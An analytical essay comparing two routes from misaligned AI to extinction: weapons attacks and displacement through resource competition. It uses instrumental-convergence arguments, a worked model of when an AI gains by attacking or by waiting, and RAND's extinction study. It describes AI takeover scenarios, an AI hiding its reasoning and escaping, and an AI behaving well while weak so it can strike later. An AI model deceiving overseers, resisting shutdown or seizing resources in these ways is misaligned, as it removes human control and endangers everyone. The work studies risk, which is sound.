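# Weapons or competition for resources: which route from misaligned AI to human extinction is more dangerous

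## The two routes and the ways to measure harm

Some people who build and study artificial intelligence think it could kill every human. Most of their arguments concern superintelligence, an AI system that would be more capable than people at nearly every mental task and that nobody has built yet. They fear that someone will build one, that its goals will differ from what its makers intended, and that people will be unable to stop it.

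People who fear that misaligned AI could cause human extinction disagree about how it would happen. Some expect AI to use weapons, such as an engineered virus, nuclear missiles or swarms of armed drones. Others expect people to die as many wild animals have, because something more capable needed the land. In this scenario, factories, power stations and data centres spread, food runs short, and the AI systems in control of the planet have no reason to keep people alive. People who hold this view often compare it to how Homo sapiens displaced the Neanderthals.

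The question reached the general press in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade; his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%, according to Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026) reported that Coxon also admitted he found specific scenarios very hard to convey.

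### What the terms mean

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses a slightly stricter definition, in which the goals are ones that no human desires. Neither definition requires malice or consciousness. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) similarly argue that catastrophe in general requires neither hostility nor an explicit intention to do harm. A terrorist getting an obedient AI to design a virus is a separate problem, usually called misuse, even if a misaligned AI could design the same virus.

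Takeover means that AI systems seize effectively all power from people without their consent. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, excludes power that AIs acquire by paying or trading with people, so long as the AIs largely keep their side of the deals. A takeover need not kill anyone. The possible results in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) include humanity losing control of its own future, losing the capacity to lead flourishing lives, and going extinct.

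The attack route is harm done by using weapons against people on purpose. The displacement route is harm done by taking or spoiling what people need to live, whether or not anyone attacks them. The two differ in purpose. If an AI poisons a river to kill the people downstream, that is an attack, but if its chip factories poison the river and it takes no account of who drinks from it, that is displacement. Both can kill people, but an attacker can stop once enough people have died to serve its aim, while pollution has no such stopping point.

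The ways one species can drive another extinct roughly match this division. In a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema* arguing that extinction by a rogue AI is very unlikely, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues listed three: competition for resources, hunting and over-consumption, and changes to the climate or habitat. Hunting is close to the attack route, and the other two make up displacement. Richards and colleagues thought that none of these applied to AI at the time, since people supply its energy, chips and networks.

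"Conventional weapons" strictly means arms other than nuclear, chemical and biological ones, such as rifles, artillery, ordinary bombs and most armed drones. In arguments about AI, people often use the phrase loosely for any weapon that already exists, including nuclear warheads, as opposed to things nobody has invented yet, such as self-copying microscopic machines. Someone who claims that AI would kill us with conventional weapons may therefore mean drones and bombs, or the world's whole arsenal, which could kill far more people. In a book chapter on military AI and global catastrophe, Maas, Matteucci and Cooke treated swarms of autonomous weapons and the intersection of AI and nuclear weapons as separate scenarios.

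### The case for each view

The argument for weapons starts from how weak an AI would be when it had only just gone wrong. It would own no mines or factories, and people could still switch it off. Covering the planet with its own industry would take a lot of visible construction. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, observed in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that factories need planning permission, and that courts and protesters can delay construction. He ranked bioweapons and nuclear war as more likely than an AI converting the planet's matter to its own ends, though he thought humans simply destroying themselves was likelier than any of these. Weapons would let an AI avoid the delays of building its own industry. Nuclear warheads already exist. A virus multiplies in its victims, so a small laboratory might do what would otherwise take an army. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures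 Project, a forecasting group, told reporters for Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that he could easily imagine a much smarter AI tricking somebody into making and releasing one.

Governments might also give an AI the means to kill people on their own initiative. In The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*, Michael Klare described automated decision systems that the major military powers are rushing to create, which could tell soldiers where, when and how to kill. An AI would have a reason to strike early, because people who built one superintelligence can build a second with rival goals. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in *But why would the AI kill us?* that getting rid of people sounds much easier than watching them closely enough to stop them from building another.

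Displacement requires fewer assumptions about what the AI wants. The AI needs no plan to kill people and no interest in them. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, summarizes the reasoning of twelve speakers in a few steps. AI systems become far more capable than people and pursue goals unconnected with human welfare. Almost any goal gives them reasons to preserve themselves and acquire resources, and most possible goals have no place for humans. The systems therefore compete with people, override them or push them aside. Soares also makes a version of this argument, which suggests that the two views are not strict rivals. In his version, if more computers would serve an AI's goal and it has no reason to maintain a habitat for people, then by default it remakes the world into one where people cannot live.

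Displacement would also be more thorough than weapons, which have trouble reaching the last few people on islands, in mountains and in submarines. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, from the educational project AISafety.info, points out that a bomb has a blast radius and a pandemic runs into antibodies, while a growing industrial civilisation stops only when it runs out of matter and energy. No island is remote enough to escape if the whole atmosphere heats up. This assumes that the AI gets as far as having such an industry, and proponents of the weapons view doubt it could do that while people were still able to object.

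### Means, cause of death and motive

Suppose an army invades a country for its oil, and most of the civilians who die there die of hunger. Guns were the means, oil was the motive, and hunger was the cause of death. It would be odd to ask whether the guns or the oil was more dangerous, because that compares a means with a motive. A fair amount of the argument about AI makes the same kind of comparison.

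"Weapons" describes how an AI would gain control, and sometimes what would then kill people. "Resources" describes why the AI would act at all, and sometimes also what would kill people. The two routes are direct alternatives only as causes of death, so Greenblatt separates deaths in the takeover itself from deaths through later industrial expansion and from deaths that an AI wants for their own sake.

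These answers can occur in any combination. An AI with no interest in people's land could attack them to stop them from switching it off. It could also want their land and buy it without using weapons. So a strong argument that AI systems would seek resources does little to show that people would die of displacement, because the same motive could lead to war. Proof that no weapon can kill everyone also would not show that people were safe from an AI that had used weapons to win.

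The scenarios can also be sorted by intent. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all people by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. It borrows the legal doctrine of transferred intent, so an attempt to kill some people that ends up killing nearly everyone counts as intentional. If an AI killed half of humanity with a virus and then let the rest starve as its factories spread, this taxonomy would treat the whole event as one intentional catastrophe, whereas sorting by cause of death would attribute half the deaths to attack and half to displacement.

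### Three sequences

*Attack alone.* The model in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has three boxes: an AI with superintelligent capabilities, then bioweapons and drones, then human extinction. A fuller version might run as follows. The AI gets into a laboratory by fraud or persuasion. It releases a pathogen that spreads widely before anyone notices, and drones hunt down the people who took shelter. The last person dies before the AI has built anything large. Two steps carry most of the weight here. The weapons have to reach everyone, and the AI has to keep its own power and hardware running after the people who maintained them are gone. (It could skip the second if it did not mind its own end, but few goals are served by that.)

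*Displacement alone.* Critch and Tsimerman wrote a story of this kind in which nobody means to kill humanity. Businesses hand their correspondence to language models. Humanoid robots become common, people befriend them, and one jurisdiction after another grants them legal rights. Robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon make and buy most of what the economy produces, leaving people a minority of both consumers and voters. Then farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops. Food dwindles, and in some regions pollution rises to levels that harm people but not machines. Some people protest violently, and the machines kill them. Within a few years of the end of farming, most of the remaining humans have starved or died of other side effects.

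The story includes some violence, but the hunger would have happened anyway. It also doesn't fit Greenblatt's definition of takeover well, since most of the power changes hands through trade, elections and courts. People could apparently die out without a takeover in his sense. The story ends with *most* people dead, which is some way from extinction, as the arithmetic below shows.

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which The Spectator summarised, describes an attack followed by displacement. An AI called Sable, running on 200,000 chips, hides its reasoning from its engineers and escapes. It gathers human followers, funds organised crime, and uses money from a gambler it has manipulated to set up a robotics and bioweapons laboratory in a remote barn. Once it no longer needs people, it builds tiny factories and generators that copy themselves every hour.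 Solar cells darken the sky, the crops fail, the oceans boil, and everyone still alive dies.

If an AI uses weapons first and takes resources afterwards, the weapons only have to break organised resistance, not kill everyone. AISafety.info suggests that an AI might ignore remote survivors, since they would pose no threat unless they began to rebuild civilisation, and its industry would eventually reach them anyway. An AI could also begin by taking land peacefully, then turn to force when people resist.

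### Three measures of harm

Some people use AI "doom" to mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* points out. Two experts who both put the chance of doom at 20% may therefore be estimating the chances of different outcomes.

The simplest measure of harm is the number of deaths. When outcomes are uncertain, forecasters use expected deaths. They multiply the number of deaths in each outcome by its probability and add the results. With 8.3 billion people now alive, a 50% chance that everyone dies and a certainty that half of humanity dies both give 4.15 billion expected deaths.

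Extinction means the death of every human. Measured by deaths, it is only about 1% worse than a catastrophe that kills 99% of people (8.3 billion deaths against 8.217 billion). But that catastrophe would leave 83 million survivors, roughly the population of Germany, who may have children and rebuild. Michael Vermeer, who led a RAND study of AI and extinction, wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest, similarly counted fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would leave 830,000, which is 166 times that threshold. To get below it, a disaster would have to kill all but about one person in 1.7 million.

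Humans can lose control to AI without anyone dying. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky describes the danger as AI systems that disempower humans entirely and bring about a future with little that humans value. People in such a future might still be fed and housed but have no say in anything that mattered. An AI could also release a plague that kills billions and still fail to take control from human governments.

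One route can therefore be more dangerous than the other by one measure and less dangerous by another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 10% chance of happening, and that if it happens, it kills 60% of people and the survivors regain control half the time. Suppose also that displacement has a 3% chance of happening, and that if it happens, it always ends human control and kills everyone.

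| Measure | Attack | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 6% of people (498 million) | 3% of people (249 million) |
| Chance of permanent loss of control | 5% | 3% |
| Chance of extinction | 0% | 3% |

Attack causes twice as many expected deaths as displacement, but only displacement ends the species. People who agree on these facts could still differ over which route is worse, because someone who cares mostly about people now alive would worry more about attack, while someone who cares mostly about whether there will be people in a thousand years would worry more about displacement.

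The ranking of the two routes also depends on the time limit. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, while Greenblatt counts any extinction that takeover causes within 300 years. A virus can kill within months. How long it would take to replace farmland with machinery or heat the oceans depends on how fast an AI could build, which nobody knows. A ten-year limit therefore favours the attack route, while a 300-year limit gives displacement time to kill the survivors of an attack.

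## Why a misaligned AI would take resources, and whether it would fight for them

Nobody has seen a superintelligence choose between trading with people and attacking them, so predictions of what it would do rest on reasoning about its goals. The method is to start with something the AI wants, work out what would help it succeed, and check whether that would be bad for people. This can show that an AI would have a motive to do something harmful, but it is much weaker evidence about how often people will build AI systems that act on that motive.

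### Why almost any goal calls for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that without special precautions, a chess-playing robot would gather resources with no regard for anyone else's safety. He assumed little about how the machine works. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of his lecture on the paper, he defined an intelligent system as anything that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever its goal or design.

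Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as it can against good players. It can't win while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would help it find better moves, and money, which would pay for chess books and tutors. Robbing a bank would serve its goal as well as earning the money. The goal gives it no reason to avoid robbery, or killing an engineer who keeps trying to unplug it, unless the crime would reduce the number of games it wins.

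Omohundro called these tendencies drives, meaning that a system will act on them unless something counteracts them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word because it suggests an urge. He pointed out that people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want. An AI could likewise seek resources because they help it achieve its other goals, without wanting them for their own sake.

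Bostrom split the argument into two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine far cleverer than any person might want only to calculate the digits of pi. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being stopped. Bostrom's list of shared aims also includes keeping their goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent and improving their technology.

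It is less obvious that an AI would want resources without limit. Bostrom argued that an AI would have reason to acquire more than the computers it needs to run on, even if it lacked the human motive of impressing others with wealth. Advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including more computers, backups and defences. Getting more would also become easier. Once an AI could build a spacecraft that copies itself from the materials it finds, a single successful launch could eventually settle much of the universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the surplus to protect it.

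An AI with a goal that sounds finite may also keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagined an AI that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could check the count repeatedly, becoming very slightly more certain each time. It would keep acquiring resources for more checks as long as it had nothing better to do and could check without giving up anything it valued.

### From "more would help" to "people lose theirs"

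An AI that wants more resources would not necessarily take them from people. Omohundro noted that most resources are in space, so an AI could want the whole galaxy and still leave farmland alone. For people to lose what they live on, three more things must be true. The AI must gain something by taking what people use, either because Earth's resources are the easiest to reach or because it will eventually take everything. It must have no stronger reason to leave people their share. And it must be able to take that share.

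Bostrom wrote that an agent with a goal like calculating pi would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate threats to itself. In a footnote, he added that humans might be threats and "certainly constitute physical resources". Human bodies do contain useful atoms, and wheat fields catch sunlight that an AI could use. Whether these are worth taking depends on how much the AI would give up by sparing people, which could be very little if it had the rest of the solar system to draw on.

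Goals that look compatible can conflict when resources are scarce. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, described one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. A world of red cubes could satisfy both, but if each project might fail for lack of energy, the two people become rivals for energy. Similarly, an AI that wants to prove theorems would compete with a farmer if both needed water from the same river.

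Grace also doubted that AI systems would pursue their goals so relentlessly. The argument that an AI with a goal would try to control everything works for a utility maximiser, which always picks the action that scores best by a fixed measure of outcomes. No physical machine can do all the calculation this requires, so real systems fall somewhere short of it. A thermostat pursues a temperature only very weakly, while a far more ambitious one might upgrade the house, fund research and found a mining empire to keep the room at 68 degrees. Grace thought that many useful systems could be far less ambitious than that. An AI that runs a supermarket chain might forecast demand and plan strategy without ever considering whether to seize the world's power stations. Customers might also prefer such a system if more relentless ones kept causing damage.

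This seems to me the most serious gap in the argument from goals, though it narrows as developers build systems to find their own ways to finish long tasks. A system rewarded only for results benefits more from an unexpected route than a system that follows a routine does.

Other philosophers have disputed the convergence claim. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory, the mathematics of rational choice, to ask what an agent would tend to do if its desires were random. He found biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping one's present desires, but neither is a bias towards acquiring resources. His result is less reassuring than it may sound, because the usual argument is that resources put an agent in a better position later, and a fair test has to include choices where they could do so. Developers also pick ambitious goals rather than random ones,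 and money and computers plainly help with a goal such as making a company profitable.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenged how people use the claim that power is useful for most goals in arguments about AI risk. They use it to support both the prediction that AI systems will seek power and the view that useful goals which give no reason to seek power are hard to find. Someone could accept the claim and still doubt either conclusion. A plumber would find a billion dollars useful, but most plumbers don't try to get it because they would probably lose too much by trying.

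Bostrom also wrote that expansion may be a waste of effort for an AI that has no easy way to gather or use raw materials, or that faces rivals of similar power. His argument for unlimited acquisition is strongest for an AI with no serious opposition. A newly misaligned AI would not be in that position, because it would share the planet with several billion people who own almost everything on it.

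### Reasons to attack and reasons to wait

In his 2013 article, Omohundro listed trade, manipulation, theft, domination and murder as ways to get resources that belong to others. An AI that wants desert land for solar panels could rent it. Using force makes sense only if the AI expects to do better that way.

An AI might attack early because people could switch it off or, as Soares argued, build a rival superintelligence. Omohundro wrote that whoever takes resources first can use them for longer and keep them from others.

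Some of these problems have peaceful solutions. Omohundro expected AI systems to scatter copies of themselves, so that losing any one of them would matter less. An AI with hidden copies on several continents has less reason to kill a person who could shut one of them down. But the copies would also help it win a fight, which could make an attack more tempting.

A misaligned AI has reason to wait, because if it attacks and loses, it probably gets no second chance. Fighting would also destroy things it wants. In *Creating a Cooperative Future* (2009), the abstract of another talk, Omohundro suggested that conflict between intelligent machines could turn into a contest in complexity. Each side would make itself so complicated that its opponent had to waste resources keeping track of it. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought the waste would give both sides a reason to make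 peace. He also thought such a contest might let weaker parties survive beside stronger ones, because setting a hard puzzle seems to take much less effort than solving it.

This would help people less than it would help a weaker AI, because people depend on farmland to eat. Encryption can make a message hard for even a much more powerful computer to read, but it can't protect farmland.

### A worked example

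These invented numbers show which facts matter. Suppose that everything on Earth an AI could use is worth 100 units to it. People offer it 30 units in return for its work. The AI thinks there is a 90% chance that people will keep the deal and a 10% chance that they will shut the AI down, leaving it with nothing. Accepting the deal is therefore worth 0.9 × 30 = 27 units.

If the AI attacks and wins, it gets 80 of the 100 units, because the fighting destroys the other 20. If it loses, it gets nothing. An attack with a chance *p* of winning is therefore worth 80*p* units on average, which is more than 27 when *p* is above about 34%.

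That assumes the AI can use what it conquers. If people still run the mines, power stations and chip factories, the AI might get only 25 units from winning before its machines wear out. An attack is then worth 25*p*, which is less than the deal even if the AI is certain to win.

| Chance of winning | Deal | Attack while it needs human labour | Attack once machines do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 | 2.5 | 8 |
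| 30% | 27 | 7.5 | 24 |
| 40% | 27 | 10 | 32 |
| 90% | 27 | 22.5 | 72 |
| 100% | 27 | 25 | 80 |

The AI's goal is the same in every row. Bostrom gives the example of a machine built to calculate pi, which might cooperate with people for as long as that yields more digits, and destroy them as soon as that would yield more. An AI's good behaviour while it is weak is therefore poor evidence of how it would behave when strong.

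People could respond by offering more. When the AI has a 90% chance of winning the 80 units that survive the fighting, it can expect 72 units from an attack, and people can expect 8. Both sides would do better than in a war if the AI got 75 units and people got 25, provided both were sure to keep the deal. A division like this always exists because fighting destroys some of the resources.

People and the AI may not trust each other to keep an agreement. If the AI thinks there is more than a 28% chance that people will break it, even an offer of all 100 units is worth less to the AI than attacking. People, in turn, worry that an AI with 75 units will be stronger next year and will demand the rest. Bostrom suggested that an AI might make keeping its promises one of its final goals and let others verify the change. Omohundro credited Carl Shulman with a similar but harsher idea, that an agent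 could make itself want revenge so that others are afraid to harm it. Both ideas would require a reliable way to inspect an AI's goals.

The calculation also changes if the AI wants less. Suppose it wants only 30 of the 100 units. The same deal now gives it a 90% chance of getting everything it wants, so it attacks only if its chance of winning is above 90%. It would then be fighting to avoid being shut down, and would have a reason to stop once people could no longer do that. An AI with unlimited wants would have a reason to keep going and take the land. So an AI with limited wants might cause loss of control and many deaths, but one with unlimited wants is more likely to go on to cause extinction.

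Whether an AI attacks also depends on how it expects its chances to change. Suppose an AI no longer needs human labour, and that winning is worth 80 units to it and losing is worth nothing. It has a 40% chance of winning today and would have a 90% chance in a year. Attacking now is worth 0.4 × 80 = 32 units, and attacking in a year would be worth 72. If there is a 30% risk that people discover its plans or build a stronger rival in the meantime, waiting is worth 0.7 × 72 = 50.4, so it waits. If the risk is 60%, waiting is worth only 28.8, so it attacks at once. Fear of a rival can therefore push an AI into an attack that will probably fail. Such an attack might kill many people and still leave the survivors in charge.

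### The objection that AI needs people

In a 2023 *Noema* article, Richards and colleagues mainly argued that AI remains dependent on people, which would put it in the "needs human labour" column of the table. They were responding to the idea, which many people draw from the story of the Neanderthals, that a more intelligent species naturally eliminates a less intelligent one. They argued that intelligence doesn't decide such cases. Their example was the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when plants diversified rapidly and changed the atmosphere. They counted this among the causes of a mass extinction that removed three-quarters of all species, presumably including many that were more intelligent than plants.

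The plants are a worrying example of the displacement route in its purest form. They helped to wipe out most species just by growing, without any hostility or intelligence.

The stronger part of the article explained why AI did not fit any of the three ways one species can wipe out another, which are competing with it for resources, hunting it and altering its habitat. AI was not competing with people for resources, because it depended on people to supply them. Richards and colleagues wrote that a superintelligence would presumably notice this and protect people, for the same reason that people should protect the plants that make their oxygen. AI could not physically hunt anyone. It might kill huge numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would first have to build such systems, and people could object. AI's carbon emissions were minuscule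 compared with those of construction and transport, and people decided whether to build more data centres.

They accepted that this could change if machines did all the mining, shipping, chip-making, cable-laying and building of power plants, and managed the supply chains too. A superintelligence might then conclude that humans were a drain on resources and kill them. But they expected such an economy to take a long time to build, and thought people could intervene at each major step. They thought robotics would keep lagging behind AI software, which benefits from nearly instant copying and exponential growth in computing power. They made that judgement in 2023, and humans would lose this protection if robotics caught up.

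Bees offer a more hopeful version of the same argument. People could exterminate bees if they tried, and bees do sting. But bees pollinate crops and would be difficult to replace, so people have a selfish reason to keep them alive and even protect them. Humans might be similarly useful to an AI, as workers, as a source of knowledge, or in ways that neither side has thought of yet. Unlike bees, humans could also talk to the AI and negotiate.

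The comparison with bees supports the claim that a large gap in power need not end in slaughter, but it does not show that the weaker side would stay useful. Bees are safe, to the extent that they are, because nobody has a cheaper pollinator. Under the economic principle of comparative advantage, the weaker party can gain from trade even if the other is better at everything, but the principle does not guarantee that those gains will buy enough food.

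The obvious reply to Richards and colleagues is that an AI stops depending on people once machines can run the supply chains. The change could be abrupt. In the table, an attack with a 90% chance of winning goes from being worth less than the deal to more than twice as much, even though the AI's goals stay the same. To end the dependence, machines must be able to do every essential job, including repairing one another. A million factory robots would not free an AI from people if it still needed human technicians to maintain the chip plants.

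Checkpoints help only if people use them, and each step towards automation would make somebody money. A misaligned AI would also have every reason to behave well until the last step was complete. Richards and colleagues considered whether an AI might persuade people to build what it needed, and they proposed investing in AI literacy and technical defences, as organisations already do against phishing emails. That should stop some manipulation, but phishing still works often enough that criminals keep using it. It's also hard to see what training would help a board of directors turn down a cheaper factory when nothing about the offer looks sinister.

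Checkpoints are better at stopping displacement than at stopping an attack from a small laboratory, because solar panels covering a continent would be impossible to hide. The AI's dependence on people discourages such an attack, since an AI that killed its maintenance workers would soon stop running.

An AI's dependence on people also protects some of them more than others. The AI would need the workers who keep it running, along with the farmers, doctors and others who keep those workers alive. If that hypothetically came to 100 million people, the AI would have no such reason to spare the other 8.2 billion. Its dependence could therefore prevent extinction for decades while doing little to prevent a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone.

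All of this assumes an AI that understands its own position. An AI that overestimated what its robots could do might attack too soon and break down a few months after its victims died. Richards and colleagues themselves thought that a flawed, not especially intelligent system was more likely than a superintelligence to cause mass deaths if somebody connected it to nuclear weapons.

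## How many people weapons could kill

An AI with a motive to attack people might still lack the means to kill them all. In a 2022 post on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky left the question of motive for later and argued that advanced AI could defeat all of humanity if anything pointed it towards that goal. By "defeat" he meant killing everyone, enslaving them or holding them by force.

Killing everyone is much the hardest of the three, because the AI would have to find the remote survivors whom a conqueror could ignore.

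### Nuclear war, pathogens and heat

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, was published in May 2025 by RAND, an American research institute. It began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The researchers thought people were too adaptable, numerous and scattered for AI to wipe out with any tool it might have. They tried to disprove the hypothesis by working out how an AI might exploit nuclear war, pathogens and climate change, which many people already see as threats to the species. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that they asked whether an AI could succeed and ignored whether it would try. They did not count a collapse of civilisation that left survivors as extinction.

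The hypothesis is easier to defend than it sounds, because a scenario can be plausible, and even fairly likely, without being *conclusively* an extinction threat. If the team had failed to disprove the hypothesis, that would not have shown that the risk was small.

Vermeer's team was most confident about nuclear war. It concluded that some people would probably survive even if an AI fired every warhead in the world. Nine countries have a little over 12,000 warheads, or about one for every 690,000 people. The explosions could not reach everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland. Most of the danger to people far from the explosions would come from nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail.

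The team considered three ways an AI might start such a war. A government could give the AI a part in launch decisions, or the AI could deceive the people who make those decisions or gain control of the weapons through computer networks. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". That conclusion does not rule out an AI causing the worst war in history.

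Whether nuclear weapons could cause extinction also depends on how many exist. The Debrief quoted Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, as saying that today's arsenals probably could not, but that a determined country could build one that plausibly would. An AI that ran a country or had its own factories could presumably do the same. It would need to produce weapons for a long time without interruption, and an AI with that much freedom would already have most of what it needed.

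Nuclear war could also make later catastrophes more likely or more deadly. A commenter on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed that nuclear war was not a direct extinction risk but warned that it could wreck international cooperation and lead to the release of other arsenals, such as bioweapons, while weakening the defences against them. The RAND researchers similarly said that survivors would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe. In the usual terminology, set out in *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a collapse from which people never recovered would be an existential catastrophe, but it would be extinction only if the survivors eventually died out.

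The RAND team was less sure about pathogens. They could not determine whether an engineered pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. Vermeer thought a lethality close to 100% was probably achievable, and that the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves when they saw what was happening elsewhere.

Isolation could protect many people from even a very lethal pathogen. Suppose, for illustration, that a pathogen reaches 99.9% of people and kills 99.99% of those it reaches. About 830,000 people survive the infection, and another 8.3 million never catch it. Even if the pathogen killed everyone it reached, those 8.3 million would survive.

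An AI would therefore have to find the isolated groups and kill them some other way, while power stations and data centres were losing their staff. The RAND researchers wrote that the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". To act in the physical world, the AI would need either human helpers or robots that could do most kinds of physical work.

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objected in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI could hire people or persuade them to do the work. This is a good objection to the claim that an AI would need robots first, at least for the early stages. Hired people could unknowingly help an AI start a pandemic, but it is harder to see how they would help it kill the survivors, since by then they would be dead or hiding from the disease themselves.

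An AI might also combine several weapons. The RAND researchers noted that a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99% of people if other weapons then destroyed the surviving population centres. But 1% of humanity is 83 million people, and many of them would be farmers, herders and fishermen who live far from any population centre.

Vermeer's team judged deliberate heating of the planet to be the most dangerous threat it examined. Some gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Industry can make them in bulk, and enough of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. The team did not think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move to wherever they could still live, including the poles. According to The Sociable, the researchers called heating the planet with such gases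 "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI would help, since people could in principle do the same without it.

This scenario, the most complete killing method in RAND's study, is an attack because somebody plans it in order to kill people. But it kills by making the planet unlivable, as the displacement route does, so the attacker doesn't have to find survivors.

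### What the attacker would need

Vermeer's team listed four things an AI would need to carry out any of these plans:

- the aim of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without human maintainers

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. They also thought it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident.

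Present systems seem to fall well short. Axios reported that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Most of these abilities come from software, which can improve quickly. An AI that did without human maintainers would also need robots, which Richards and colleagues expected to improve more slowly.

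The first item on RAND's list, intent, is more doubtful than the others. The researchers argued that nobody could unintentionally heat the planet enough to threaten extinction, because they would have to hide the work from human observers. But an AI would need to hide it only if the observers could stop it. If people had already lost control, an AI could openly fill the air with harmful gases as waste from making something else. RAND's conclusion that extinction requires intent therefore holds while people still run the factories and can close them. It has little bearing on the displacement route, where large-scale killing begins mainly after people have lost that power.

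The Observatory also complained that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to nuclear weapons, pathogens and climate change. One reader replied that a rogue AI would still have a limited number of tools, and that critics should name one RAND had missed. The reader is right that cleverness does not remove physical limits, since no plan can turn 12,000 warheads into 12 million. But RAND's team picked its three scenarios because people already worried about them, and studying those three can't show that every other scenario would fail.

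### Guns, bombs and drones

RAND's three scenarios leave out strictly conventional weapons, which have killed far more people in war than nuclear, chemical and biological weapons have. The figures below are rounded from common historical estimates, some of which are disputed.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population | Share of the group or country |
|---|---|---|---|
| World War I | 15–20 million | about 1% | – |
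| World War II | 70–85 million | about 3% | – |
| The Holocaust | 6 million Jews | 0.3% | two-thirds of Europe's Jews |
| Cambodia, 1975–79 | 1.5–2 million | 0.04% | about a quarter of Cambodians |
| Rwanda, 1994 | at least 500,000 Tutsi | 0.01% | about three-quarters of Rwanda's Tutsi |

World War II killed about 12 million people a year on average. The world's population now grows by about 70 million a year, so a war that killed 12 million a year would not stop it from growing. A war that killed the same share of people as World War II did would kill about 270 million over six years, or 45 million a year, which is also too few to stop the growth.

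Those totals also include many people who weren't killed by weapons. Hunger and disease caused perhaps a quarter or more of the deaths in World War II. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge executed huge numbers of people and starved or worked huge numbers more to death. Taking people's food has been one of the main ways that wars and dictatorships kill.

It would be hard to kill everyone with conventional weapons because each weapon kills few people and has to be made, transported, supplied with fuel or ammunition, and aimed. Suppose an AI's factories produced 10 million armed drones a year, and one in five killed somebody. That would be 2 million deaths a year, so killing everyone alive today would take more than 4,000 years. Doing it in one year would require more than 41 billion drones, or five per person. The drones would also become less effective as the war went on, because the last few thousand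 people, in forests, mines and cellars, would be harder to find than people in a crowded city.

An AI could shorten this by expanding production. If the factories doubled their output every year, they would have made 41 billion drones by the thirteenth year. But they would need far more metal, energy and chips than any arms industry has ever used. By then the AI would own an enormous industrial economy, and its mines and power stations might threaten people as much as the drones.

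The right-hand column of the table is more alarming. The killers in Rwanda murdered about three-quarters of the Tutsi in roughly 100 days, and many used machetes and clubs. They did not need advanced weapons because they controlled most of the country, with officials, radio stations, roadblocks and neighbours who knew who lived where. In all three genocides, the killers had political control of the places where their victims lived until an army drove them out. Conventional weapons have never come close to wiping out humanity, but they have killed most of a people when one side could search every house and the other could not fight back.

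### Whether robots change the limits

According to the summary in the audio edition of his Cold Takes post, Karnofsky thought that AI systems with human-like skills would endanger civilisation, even without superintelligence, if they wanted to disempower people and were about as numerous as people. But without bodies, even a billion such systems couldn't guard a prison or repair a power line. Robots could do some of this physical work for them.

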